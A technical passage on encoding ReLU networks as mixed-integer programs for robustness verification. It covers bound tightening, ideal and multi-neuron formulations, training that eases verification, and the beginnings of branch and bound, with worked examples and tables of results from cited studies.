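An LP can use both lower sides of every triangle at once, whereas CROWN must choose one lower line per neuron, so the LP bound is never looser than CROWN's. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) state in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN cannot give a tighter bound than the LP, although α-CROWN can match it. For z3, the LP and CROWN give the same bound.

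The drawback is that every neuron requires two LPs. The convolutional digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs would need nearly 100,000 LPs per image if no faster method settled some neurons first. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that the computation scales badly to deep and large networks. The LPs within a layer don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that solving relaxed problems is still the usual practice in optimisation-based tightening.

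### One smaller MILP per bound

If the indicators of the earlier layers must be 0 or 1, the same maximisation gives the exact bound. This MILP is smaller than the verification problem because it leaves out all later layers, but in the worst case its solution time still grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons in the earlier layers.

The solver doesn't have to finish, because while it maximises z it maintains a proven upper limit that is a valid u at any moment and falls as the search proceeds. Tjeng and colleagues point this out in response to Cheng and colleagues, who had claimed the opposite. The best value found so far is not a safe choice for u, since it may be below the true maximum. For example, if a solver maximising a1 + a2 at ε = 0.2 has found a point with a value of 0.3 and proved a limit of 0.5, the true maximum is 0.4, so 0.5 is safe but 0.3 would exclude real inputs.

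Grimstad and Andersson compared the methods on ten small networks with random, untrained weights. Interval arithmetic gave an average width of 3.66, LPs gave 1.94 and MILPs gave 1.26.

### Rolling windows of layers

For deep networks, even these smaller MILPs become too hard, so Zhao and colleagues include only a few consecutive layers in each one. With a window of three layers, the MILP for a neuron in the fourth hidden layer starts from the outputs of the first hidden layer and lets them vary independently within their known bounds. Dropping the earlier layers can only enlarge the set of possible values, so the computed bounds are valid but may be looser. After bounding the neurons in one layer, the method moves the window one layer deeper.

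They tested this on 85 queries about digit classifiers with two, four or six hidden layers of 256 neurons. The windows were two, three and five layers long, and each MILP had 30 seconds. A MILP also stopped early once it had proved its neuron stable. The solver then used the resulting bounds in the full verification problem, with a limit of 20 minutes in total:

| Source of the bounds | Mean width | Mean unstable neurons | Time on bounds | Time on final MILP | Queries settled |
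|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,028 | 634 | 3.5 s | 709 s | 37 |
| CROWN | 96 | 302 | 3.5 s | 346 s | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 269 | 4.9 s | 341 s | 61 |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 12.9 | 102 | 121 s | 81 s | 79 |
| MILPs over windows | 12.4 | 102 | 90 s | 65 s | 80 |

The counts are out of about 756 neurons per query, which matches the number after the first hidden layer. The windows gave slightly narrower bounds than the full MILPs, probably because the solver gets further on smaller problems in 30 seconds. The method fails if the window is too short. In one network with four hidden layers, two-layer windows stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth, while three-layer windows did almost as well as the full MILPs.

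The times for the MILP bounds depend on a lot of hardware. Zhao and colleagues tightened the bounds for all 256 neurons of a layer in parallel on 512 processor threads, so 90 seconds of wall-clock time can amount to nearly 13 hours of thread time. The comparison also leaves out LP bounds.

### Stopping once a neuron is stable

Most neurons don't need the slower methods. Once a neuron is provably stable, better bounds cannot improve its encoding. The progressive tightening of Tjeng and colleagues uses this fact to save time:

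1. List the available methods from fastest to slowest.
2. Compute an upper bound with the current method. If the best upper bound so far is at most 0, record the neuron as inactive and stop.
3. Compute a lower bound with the same method. If the best lower bound so far is at least 0, record the neuron as active and stop.
4. Otherwise, move on to the next method. If none is left, give the neuron an indicator and use the best bounds found.

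Their verifier uses interval arithmetic first and LPs second, but the same scheme works with other methods. For z3 at ε = 0.1, interval arithmetic is enough. At ε = 0.15, the first LP proves the neuron inactive, so the verifier skips the LP for the lower bound. At ε = 0.2, the verifier runs both LPs, and the neuron still needs an indicator variable. For max pooling, the verifier stops tightening a candidate's bounds once they show that the candidate can't be the maximum.

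Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each part of their verifier by removing one at a time. The network was the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs trained with a provable bound, at ε = 0.1:

| Version of the verifier | Time on bounds | Time on final MILP | Total per image | LPs in the final search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All optimisations | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 |
| LPs for every neuron, without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 |
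| Bounds valid for all images, not just the box | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 |
| One symmetric constant M per neuron | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

Progressive tightening halved the total time and left the final search unchanged, as expected. Bounds that hold for all images can be reused, but here they saved only about two seconds per image and added 56 seconds to each search, so reusing them would take longer overall for any number of images. The table excludes the one-time computation of these bounds.

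With all the optimisations, computing bounds took 98% of the time. For more than 95% of the images, the solver then reached an answer without branching on any indicator. However, this network is a favourable case because its training had made most of its neurons stable.

### How many neurons remain unstable

The number of neurons left unstable says much more about verification time than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues report these averages per image, with ε = 0.1 for digits and 8/255 for photographs:

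| Network and training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Mean time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer, provable bound from a semidefinite program | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 4.18% |
| Digits, convolutional, PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 0.96% |
| Digits, convolutional, provable bound from an LP | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 1.89% |
| Digits, larger convolutional, provable bound from an LP | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 1.19% |
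| CIFAR-10 photographs, residual, provable bound from an LP | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 72.93% |

A network with 500 neurons took about 20 times as long as one with more than 100,000. The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain the running times either, since the largest network had by far the most and was still fairly fast. In that network, the bounds on the output scores also ruled out about seven of the nine competing classes before the search began.

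The last column shows that this stability can come with high test error. The residual network misclassifies nearly three-quarters of unperturbed photographs. The researchers also trained the 4,804-ReLU architecture with the LP bound for larger radii. The number of unstable ReLUs stayed between 116 and 173 as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.4, but the test error rose from 1.89% to 26.13%.

The neurons in these counts are only "possibly unstable", because the counts depend on the bounding method. Some may be stable, but LP bounds are too loose to prove it.

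### Whether exact bounds are worth the time

The results of Zhao and colleagues favour MILP bounds, but other evidence supports LP bounds. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) trained 96 digit classifiers and computed both kinds of bounds, allowing up to an hour for each bound. The two were very similar. The worst case was an LP bound twice as large as the MILP bound, in a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons. The gap grew exponentially from layer to layer.

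They then used the bounds in verification problems with ε = 0.18 and a one-hour limit. The solver reached optimality on the most problems with MILP bounds. LP bounds did better overall at bringing it within 1% of the optimum, including on networks with two layers of 800 neurons. MILP bounds worked best for the deepest networks. For shallow networks, even a crude bound that uses one number for a whole layer worked about as well as the others.

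Badilla and colleagues suggest LP bounds as a rule of thumb, or a mixture with crude bounds in the early layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers. Their hour of solving did not include the time spent computing bounds, which strengthens the case for LPs. But they penalized large weights when training all their networks and removed the smallest weights afterwards, and both steps make bounds easier to compute. They also tested only ten images for each combination of architecture and bound type. LPs are a sensible default, and MILPs are worth trying on deep networks if many processors are available.

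### Bounds that use the condition on the output

The bounds so far hold for every input in the box. A search for adversarial examples needs only bounds that hold for misclassified inputs, so the bounding problems can include the misclassification condition.

This is enough to prove the two-neuron network robust at ε = 0.2 without branching. Misclassification requires a1 + a2 ≥ 0.5, and the relaxation gives a1 + a2 ≤ x1 − 0.1, so x1 must be at least 0.6. Solving four LPs with the misclassification condition as a constraint raises the lower bounds on z1 and z2 from −0.4 to −0.1 and leaves the upper bounds at 0.4. Each activation is then at most 0.8·z + 0.08, so the sum is at most 1.6·x1 − 0.64. At x1 = 0.7 this bound is 0.48, which is less than 0.5, so no misclassified input exists.

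The effect is usually much weaker. Grimstad and Andersson progressively tightened the output constraint on their ten random networks, but even when the output had to equal zero, the average width of the LP bounds fell only from 1.94 to 1.91. Only MILPs that included the whole network narrowed the bounds substantially. Bounds that rely on an output constraint are also valid for only one query, because each competing class imposes a different constraint.

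### Making weights sparse and neurons stable

A developer who controls the training can tighten the bounds by changing the network, for example by setting small weights to zero. Small weights widen the intervals and add terms to every LP, often without changing the predictions much. In the 500-neuron classifier, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the hidden layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the output layer's weights to zero, then rescaled the rest. The mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16.5% to 3.2%, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The proofs apply to the sparse network, so the developer has to deploy that version.

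Xiao and colleagues combined several such steps in a digit classifier trained on PGD examples with ε = 0.1. Each row adds one step to those above it:

| Training | Test accuracy | Mean time on final MILP |
|---|---|---|
| PGD examples only | 99.17% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 99.00% | 22.0 s |
| Weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 11.7 s |
| Rarely switching ReLUs replaced by linear functions | 98.94% | 6.4 s |
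| Penalty on unstable neurons | 98.68% | 0.5 s |

The first row had a one-hour time limit and covers only 100 images, while the others had a 120-second limit, so the first improvement is hard to measure exactly. The times also leave out the 4 to 10 seconds per image spent building the model. By the last row, building the model takes longer than solving it, so the total time improves much less than the solving time.

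The penalty on unstable neurons adds −tanh(1 + u·l) to the training loss for each neuron, where l and u are the neuron's lower and upper bounds from interval arithmetic. The product u·l is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a stable one with non-zero bounds, so training pushes the bounds towards the same side of zero. With a heavier weight on this penalty, a network had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without it, and solving the final MILP took one sixty-fifth of the time. Its test accuracy was one percentage point lower.

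On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced accuracy much more. At ε = 8/255, it raised the share of test images proved robust within 120 seconds from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%.

### Training for a tight relaxation

Tsay tests penalties that target the MILP more directly. One is the average width of the neurons' bounds. Another is each unstable neuron's distance to stability, the smaller of −l and u. A third is the relaxation gap, measured by fixing the input at a training point and computing how far the relaxed output can differ from the true one. This penalty requires solving an LP during training, but the LP's dual variables, which solvers return anyway, give the gradient.

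The networks approximated standard test functions, and the MILP had to find the input with the lowest output. For one difficult function of two variables and networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, the lightest penalties gave these results:

| Penalty | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | MILP time | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 778 | over 1,800 s | 1 | 1 |
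| Bound width | 99 | 8.5 | 470 s | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| Distance to stability | 101 | 12.7 | 492 s | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| The tanh penalty of Xiao and colleagues | 125 | 741 | over 1,800 s | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 0.02 | 592 s | 0.90 | 10.9 |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 100 | near 0 | 2.5 s | 0.89 | 10.3 |

The last two columns are ratios to the network without a penalty, averaged over three functions. Penalizing the relaxation gap removed almost all of it but left every neuron unstable, so the solver still had to branch a lot. Combining this penalty with the one on bound width made the search about 200 times faster than using either alone.

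The tanh penalty probably failed because the bounds were too wide. With l = −10 and u = 10, the argument of tanh is −99, where the function is too flat to provide a useful gradient for training. Distance to stability avoids this problem because its slope stays the same however wide the bounds are.

Light penalties reduced the test error slightly, but with 100 times the weight, the combined penalty raised the average test error to 43 times that of the unpenalised networks while cutting the MILP time to 0.01 seconds. These networks are small and predict numbers instead of classes, and the MILP has to find an exact minimum over the whole input range. A robustness query covers a much smaller region and can stop as soon as the margin is provably positive, so the gains for image classifiers could be quite different.

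## Formulations tighter than big-M

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU when we know only that z lies between l and u. But z is computed from inputs that have their own bounds and are already variables in the program, so a relaxation that uses those inputs directly can be much tighter.

In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.2, z1 = 0 at both the centre of the box, (0.5, 0.5), and the corner (0.7, 0.3), so the triangle relaxation allows a1 to reach 0.2 at either point. The centre is halfway between (0.3, 0.3), where a1 = 0, and (0.7, 0.7), where a1 = 0.4, so every convex relaxation must allow the average of those outputs, 0.2, there. The corner is not an average of other points in the box, so a relaxation in terms of x1 and x2 can restrict a1 to its true value there, 0.

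*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows with a simple example that the triangle's error at such corners can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases. Let z be the sum of an even number n of inputs, each between −γ and γ. At the corner where the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, z and the true activation are both 0, but the triangle allows an activation as high as nγ/2. With 784 inputs and γ = 0.1, that is 39.2.

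### The convex hull of one neuron

The graph of a neuron over its input box is the set of points (x, a) where x is in the box and a is the neuron's output at x. The convex hull of this graph is the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter if the box is all we know about the inputs.

Anderson and colleagues use two standard terms, sharp and ideal, for the strength of a formulation. A formulation is sharp if its LP relaxation, ignoring the value of the indicator, allows exactly the convex hull of the neuron's input-output pairs. It is ideal if, in addition, the indicator is 0 or 1 at every vertex of the relaxation. The big-M encoding with separate bounds is ideal for a ReLU whose only input is z, but it is usually not even sharp for a neuron with several inputs.

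Their remedy is a family of upper limits on a. Let w_i be the weight of input i and b the bias. Let low_i be the end of the input's range where w_i·x_i is smallest, and high_i the end where it is largest. For a positive weight these are the lower and upper bounds of x_i, and for a negative weight they swap. Then for any subset I of the inputs,

a ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i(x_i − (1 − δ)·low_i) + δ(b + Σ_{i not in I} w_i·high_i).

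Two cases show that such an inequality never excludes real behaviour:

- δ = 0. The right-hand side is the sum of w_i(x_i − low_i) over I. No term is negative, so a = 0 satisfies the inequality.
- δ = 1. The right-hand side is z with every input outside I moved to the value that makes z largest. It is therefore at least z, and a = z satisfies the inequality.

Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, these limits form an ideal formulation without any extra variables. None of them is redundant if the neuron is unstable and all its weights are non-zero. For the first neuron of the running example at ε = 0.2, there are four:

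| Inputs in I | Upper limit on a1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.4·δ1 |
| x1 | x1 − 0.3 |
| x2 | x2 − 0.3 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 + x2 − 0.6 − 0.4·δ1 |

The top and bottom rows are the two big-M limits. In the middle rows, the terms with δ1 happen to cancel.

### Finding a violated inequality

A neuron with n non-zero weights has 2^n of these inequalities. For a first-layer neuron of a digit classifier with 784 inputs, that is about 10^236, which is too many to list. The solver therefore starts with the big-M encoding, solves the LP relaxation, and adds only inequalities that the solution violates. Each added inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut.

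Finding the most violated inequality takes one comparison per input. For given values of x and δ, input i contributes w_i(x_i − (1 − δ)·low_i) to the right-hand side if it is in I, and δ·w_i·high_i if it is not. The choices are independent, so taking the smaller contribution for every input gives the smallest right-hand side. If a is at most this minimum, it satisfies all 2^n inequalities.

Without cuts, the relaxation of the running example at ε = 0.2 has the solution x = (0.7, 0.5), with both indicators at 0.75 and both activations at 0.3. The comparisons for this point are:

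| Neuron | Input | Contribution in I | Contribution outside I | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | x1 | 0.625 | 0.525 | outside |
| first | x2 | 0.425 | 0.525 | in |
| second | x1 | 0.625 | 0.525 | outside |
| second | x2 | −0.325 | −0.225 | in |

For the first neuron, the smaller contributions add up to 0.95. The bias adds −1 · 0.75, so the limit is 0.2. For the second, they also give 0.2. Both activations are 0.3, so both violate their limits, which are

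- a1 ≤ x2 − 0.3
- a2 ≤ 0.7 − x2

Both inequalities hold for the real network. When the first neuron is active, a1 = x1 + x2 − 1, which is at most x2 − 0.3 because x1 ≤ 0.7. When it is inactive, a1 = 0 and x2 − 0.3 is at least 0. When the second neuron is active, a2 = x1 − x2, which is at most 0.7 − x2, again because x1 ≤ 0.7. When it is inactive, a2 = 0 and 0.7 − x2 is at least 0.

Adding the two inequalities cancels x2 and gives a1 + a2 ≤ 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.1, which is its true minimum, so the solver certifies the starting input without branching on either indicator. For a general radius ε, the same two cuts give a1 + a2 ≤ 2ε, which proves robustness for every ε below 1/4, while the triangle relaxation alone proves it only for ε below 1/6.

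### What the cuts save in practice

Anderson and colleagues tested their cuts on a small convolutional digit classifier with 97.2% accuracy, which they had not trained to be easy to verify. Each of the 100 queries paired a test image with a random wrong digit, at ε = 0.1, and had 30 minutes on one processor thread:

| Method | Mean time | Remaining gap | Queries on which it was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
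| Big-M with the new cuts, solver's own cuts off | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 |
| Extended formulation, default solver | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 |
| Big-M, default solver | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 |
| Big-M, no cuts at all | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 |

The means are shifted geometric means, which give less weight to a few very long runs. The default solver failed to finish 79 of the 100 big-M queries. Its general-purpose cuts helped, since big-M without any cuts never finished, but cuts derived from the structure of a ReLU helped much more.

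A few rounds of the new cuts nearly matched the solver's bounds in orders of magnitude less time on a larger classifier with 98.5% accuracy, at ε = 10/256. This helps a verifier that needs only a positive lower bound on the margin. These networks are still small, however. Even a perfect relaxation of each neuron does not give a perfect relaxation of the network.

The same idea improves the encoding of max pooling. Suppose p is the maximum of v1 = x1 + x2 and v2 = x1, with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, and the binary variable δ_2 is 1 when v2 is selected as the maximum. The encoding of Tjeng and colleagues bounds v1 and v2 separately, which gives p ≤ v2 + 1.1(1 − δ_2). But v1 cannot exceed v2 by more than 0.1, because x1 cancels in the difference. Anderson and colleagues bound the difference directly, which gives p ≤ v2 + 0.1(1 − δ_2) without adding variables or inequalities.

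### Copying the inputs, one by one or in groups

An older way to obtain the convex hull adds variables instead of inequalities. This extended formulation splits the input of each neuron into two parts, x = x⁰ + x¹, with the constraints

- (1 − δ)L ≤ x⁰ ≤ (1 − δ)U and w·x⁰ + (1 − δ)b ≤ 0
- δL ≤ x¹ ≤ δU and a = w·x¹ + δb ≥ 0

where L and U are the lower and upper bounds on the inputs. If δ = 1, x⁰ is zero and x¹ is the whole input, and the reverse holds if δ = 0. For a fractional δ, the constraints describe x as a weighted average of an inactive input, x⁰/(1 − δ), and an active one, x¹/δ, and give a the same average of their outputs. That is exactly the definition of the convex hull.

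At (0.7, 0.5), for example, x1 is at its upper bound, so both inputs in the average must have x1 = 0.7. When x1 = 0.7, the first neuron is inactive only if x2 ≤ 0.3, so the inactive input must be the corner (0.7, 0.3). On the segment from that corner to any active input with x1 = 0.7, a1 equals x2 − 0.3, so the relaxation gives the true value, 0.2.

The drawback of the extended formulation is its size, because every neuron needs its own copy of all its inputs. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 200 neurons would need 196,800 extra real variables if all its neurons were unstable. In the test above, the extended formulation exceeded the time limit on only 19 queries, against 79 for big-M, but took about five times as long as the cuts. Anderson and colleagues also mention that MILP researchers commonly observe such formulations solving more slowly than their tightness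 suggests.

*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise that divides a neuron's inputs into groups and applies the extended formulation to the weighted sum of each group. The relaxation is the triangle with one group and the convex hull with one group per input. Four groups per neuron would add 1,600 variables to the digit classifier instead of 196,800.

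How much the groups help depends on which inputs share one. Let z = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4, with every input between −1 and 1, and consider the corner (1, −1, 1, −1), where the true activation is 0:

| Groups | Group sums at the corner | Largest activation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| all four together | 0 | 2 |
| x1 with x2, x3 with x4 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| x1 with x3, x2 with x4 | 2 and −2 | 0 |
| each input alone | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

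Pairing x1 with x3 puts both group sums at the ends of their ranges, so the relaxation is exact at this corner. If x1 is paired with x2 instead, the sums are not both at the ends of their ranges, and the extra variables do not tighten the relaxation there. No grouping is best at every corner, so the user needs a rule of thumb for choosing one. Tsay and colleagues group inputs with similar weights.

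### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested the limits of relaxations based on z alone by solving them to optimality, which took more than 22 CPU-years. On digit and photograph classifiers, the optimal solutions did little to close the gap between what faster relaxed verifiers could prove and what PGD attacks could refute, so better algorithms for the same relaxation cannot help much.

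The inequalities of Anderson and colleagues overcome this barrier because they use the individual inputs. But they still treat each neuron separately, which also limits them. Add two neurons to the first layer of the running example, with z4 = 1 − x1 − x2 and z5 = x2 − x1, and let the competing class score a1 + a2 + a4 + a5. The four activations add up to |x1 + x2 − 1| + |x1 − x2|, which is twice the larger of |x1 − 0.5| and |x2 − 0.5|. At ε = 0.2 the competing class therefore scores at most 0.4, which is less than the correct class's 0.5.

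Relaxing the neurons separately cannot prove this. At the centre of the box, the convex hull of each neuron allows an activation of 0.2, as the first paragraphs of this section showed for a1, so the four can add up to 0.8. The triangle relaxation also gives 0.8, so the hull inequalities do not improve the bound here. Averaging the points (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) gives a1 = 0.2, while a2 = 0.2 requires averaging (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3). No single average gives all four neurons an activation of 0.2, but a relaxation that treats them separately cannot express that.

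### Inequalities that join several neurons

An inequality containing several activations can express it. In the same example,

- a1 + a2 ≤ x1 − 0.3
- a4 + a5 ≤ 0.7 − x1

and adding them bounds the competitor's score by 0.4, which is exact. To check the first inequality, consider what a1 + a2 − x1 can be in each activation pattern:

| Active neurons | a1 + a2 − x1 | Largest value in the box |
|---|---|---|
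| neither | −x1 | −0.3 |
| first only | x2 − 1 | −0.3 |
| second only | −x2 | −0.3 |
| both | x1 − 1 | −0.3 |

The second inequality follows by symmetry. But the number of patterns doubles with each neuron in the group, and the number of possible groups also grows quickly.

Multi-neuron relaxations can pay off on ordinary ReLU classifiers, but they take far longer to compute. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, compared α-CROWN, which relaxes neurons one at a time, with PRIMA, a verifier based on multi-neuron relaxations. Each digit classifier had 100 queries:

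| Layers × neurons per layer | ε | α-CROWN: proved | α-CROWN: mean time | PRIMA: proved | PRIMA: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 0.018 | 24 | 0.5 s | 71 | 113 s |
| 6 × 100 | 0.019 | 41 | 0.9 s | 80 | 331 s |
| 9 × 200 | 0.018 | 47 | 3.6 s | 79 | 886 s |

On the smallest network, a complete verifier proved 75 of the 100 queries, so PRIMA missed few provable queries. However, PRIMA took more than 200 times as long as α-CROWN. Its runs also included MILPs limited to 30 seconds, so the relaxation does not account for all the extra proofs.

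Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, try to keep most of the benefit by joining only two or three neurons. Their method works in four steps:

1. Bound every neuron with DeepPoly, a linear bound propagation method similar to CROWN.
2. Estimate the output's range with each unstable neuron fixed in each of its states. A neuron's score is the average width of that range, and the method chooses the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.
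3. For each way of adding or subtracting their activations, compute a constant for every activation pattern and keep the weakest, as in the table of patterns above.
4. Use the new inequalities in linear programs that tighten the bounds of the other neurons.

Each choice of slopes for the underlying linear bounds gives 4 inequalities for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why the method stops at three. Shmuel and Katz added it to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and used it only once per query, before the search began. They compared it with DeepPoly alone and with a version that joins nearly all unstable neurons in small groups. Each query had 14,100 seconds, and the last three columns give the number solved:

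| Activations in the network | Queries | One neuron at a time | A few neurons joined | Nearly all neurons joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
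| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative z, where a ReLU has a slope of zero. The partial method did best overall, but 65 of its 99 additional solutions came from one network, and the full method solved more on another. On easy queries, DeepPoly alone was faster. None of the networks is a pure ReLU network, so the results are only indirect evidence about pure ReLU networks. The version that joins nearly all neurons is also Shmuel and Katz's own, and an established tool such as PRIMA might have done better.

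### When a last-layer neuron needs no indicator

All the formulations so far keep one indicator per unstable neuron, but some neurons in the last hidden layer don't need one. Suppose the solver minimises the margin, which is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant. Each neuron's coefficient c in this sum is its weight in the correct class's score minus its weight in the competitor's.

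- If c > 0, a smaller activation means a smaller margin, so the solver pushes a down until it meets one of the lower limits, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. It stops at max(0, z), which is the correct value. The upper limits and the indicator have no work to do, and the user can delete them.
- If c < 0, the solver pushes a up. Only the upper limits stop it, and they are exact only if δ is 0 or 1, so the neuron needs its indicator.

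For example, if the margin were 0.5 + a1 − a2, the first neuron would need no indicator but the second would. In the running example, the margin is 0.5 − a1 − a2, so both neurons need one. When the solver maximises instead, the neurons with positive coefficients need indicators and those with negative coefficients don't.

The rule also works for a feasibility query that requires a margin of at most zero. If the solver returns an activation that is too large for a neuron with c > 0, lowering it to max(0, z) lowers the margin further, so the input is still a counterexample. The reported activations may be wrong, but running the network on the input gives the real ones.

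In earlier layers, an activation usually feeds several neurons, and lowering it may raise the margin through one and lower it through another, in which case the objective no longer pushes it in a single direction. But if every weight after the first hidden layer is non-negative, for example, minimising the output pushes every activation down, so no indicators are needed.

### SART and its measured gains

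Xu and colleagues build a verifier on this observation, which they call the Sign-Absolute Reformulation Theory (SART). They write the ReLU as a = (z + |z|)/2 and show that an absolute value in a minimised objective needs a binary variable only if its coefficient is negative. They report that this halves the number of binary variables in the last layer.

The 50% saving in indicators is a total over two problems, one minimising a neuron and the other maximising it, which together bound it from both sides. Each unstable neuron in the previous layer needs its indicator in only one of these problems, depending on the sign of its weight. The harder problem may therefore have no saving at all. In the running example, minimising z3 = a1 + a2 − 0.5 needs no indicators, but maximising it needs both, and proving that the competing class never wins requires the maximum.

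The maximum number of patterns is lowest when positive and negative weights are equally common. With ten unstable neurons, five with positive weights and five with negative weights, the two problems have at most 32 + 32 = 64 patterns between them. If all ten weights have the same sign, the maximum is 1,024 + 1 = 1,025. The standard encoding has 2,048 in both cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence that networks with balanced signs are easier to verify.

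They also state that, unless P = NP, no complete encoding can use fewer binary variables, and that the earlier layers allow no reduction. This can be true only of networks in general, not of every individual network, since networks with non-negative weights are counterexamples. Their verifier LayerABS still uses the saving in earlier layers by computing bounds layer by layer and treating each neuron it is bounding as a temporary output.

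The first test compared SART with a standard MILP encoding on ten small classifiers for digits and photographs, with 100 queries each and a limit of 2,000 seconds. SART timed out on one to six fewer queries per network. Its mean times were 1.8% to 23.5% lower when timeouts were counted as 2,000 seconds, and 10.0% to 34.4% lower when they were excluded. On seven hard queries with a limit of 20,000 seconds, SART was 1.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the standard encoding.

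The gains may be modest partly because deleting these indicators does not tighten the LP relaxation. For a neuron with c > 0, the relaxation already reaches the correct activation, and rounding δ to the neuron's true state keeps all four inequalities satisfied. Deleting the indicators only saves the solver from handling variables that could never have affected the bound. As described in the paper, the standard encoding in the comparison also uses one symmetric constant M per neuron, so the gain over an encoding with separate bounds could be different.

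LayerABS as a whole shows larger gains, but they come mostly from its staged strategy, which tries DeepPoly first, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if both attempts fail. On the 9 × 200 digit classifier, LayerABS timed out on 25 of 100 queries, compared with 47 for MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. With the standard encoding in place of SART, LayerABS timed out on 26, so SART accounted for only one of the 22 fewer timeouts.

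### Formulations found by a language model

A tighter relaxation helps only if the solver finishes sooner, which is hard to predict from the formulation. FormuEvo, a system by Yuan and colleagues, measures solving time directly. In each of five rounds, a language model combines and rewrites formulations. The system then times a solver on each candidate using 100 small instances and keeps the eight fastest. The language model also receives solver statistics, such as the quality of the relaxation and the size of the search.

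For minimum l1 distortion, the best formulation it found reduced the mean time on hard instances from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds. It differs from the starting formulation in two ways:

- Each unstable neuron has separate bounds l and u instead of one constant M.
- Each input change is the difference of two non-negative variables, one for an increase and one for a decrease, and the l1 distance is the sum of all of them.

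The formulation found by Yuan and colleagues' search contains no hull or multi-neuron inequalities. Its ReLU constraints are the four that Tjeng and colleagues published in 2017. Yuan and colleagues cite that paper for their starting formulation, but they print a weaker version with one constant per neuron. For the ReLU, the search therefore recovered a known encoding.

The tighter triangle may explain little of the speed-up. EvoCut, a related system that only adds inequalities, added the triangle limits to the starting formulation and reduced the mean time only to 67.6 seconds. Better bounds, the split input changes or the way the solver simplifies the program probably account for the rest.

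The travelling salesman problem, another of their benchmarks, gives the clearest evidence against pursuing tightness for its own sake. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 100 cities and a limit of 600 seconds, the formulation with the tightest known relaxation solved none of 100 instances, while a smaller and looser one solved all of them in a mean time of 8.3 seconds.

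## How branch and bound solves the encoded problem

A MILP solver avoids checking most of the 2^k activation patterns by fixing indicators one at a time and discarding whole groups of patterns. Its search forms a tree in which each node is a subproblem where some indicators are fixed and the others can take any value from 0 to 1. At the root, no indicator is fixed.

To look for a negative margin, the solver keeps a list of open nodes, starting with the root, and repeats these steps:

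1. Take a node from the list and solve its LP relaxation. The result is a lower bound on the margin for every pattern the node covers.
2. If useful, add cutting planes that the relaxed solution violates, and solve the LP again.
3. Prune the node if its LP is infeasible or its bound is positive.
4. Otherwise, look for a real counterexample, for instance by running the network on the input from the relaxed solution. If its margin is negative, stop.
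5. If there is none, branch. Choose an indicator that is not yet fixed and add two new nodes to the list, one with δ = 0 and one with δ = 1.

If the list becomes empty, the network is robust. The search must end, because each branching step fixes another indicator and a node with all its indicators fixed is an ordinary linear program. In the worst case, k unstable neurons produce 2^(k+1) − 1 nodes.

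To find the exact smallest margin, a solver follows the same steps but prunes by a different rule. It stores the lowest margin of any input found so far and discards a node only if the node's bound is at least that high.

### Five nodes for the two-neuron network

At ε = 0.2, with the plain big-M encoding and no cutting planes, the search goes as follows:

| Node | Fixed neurons | Input in the relaxed solution | Bound on the margin | Next step |
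|---|---|---|---|---|
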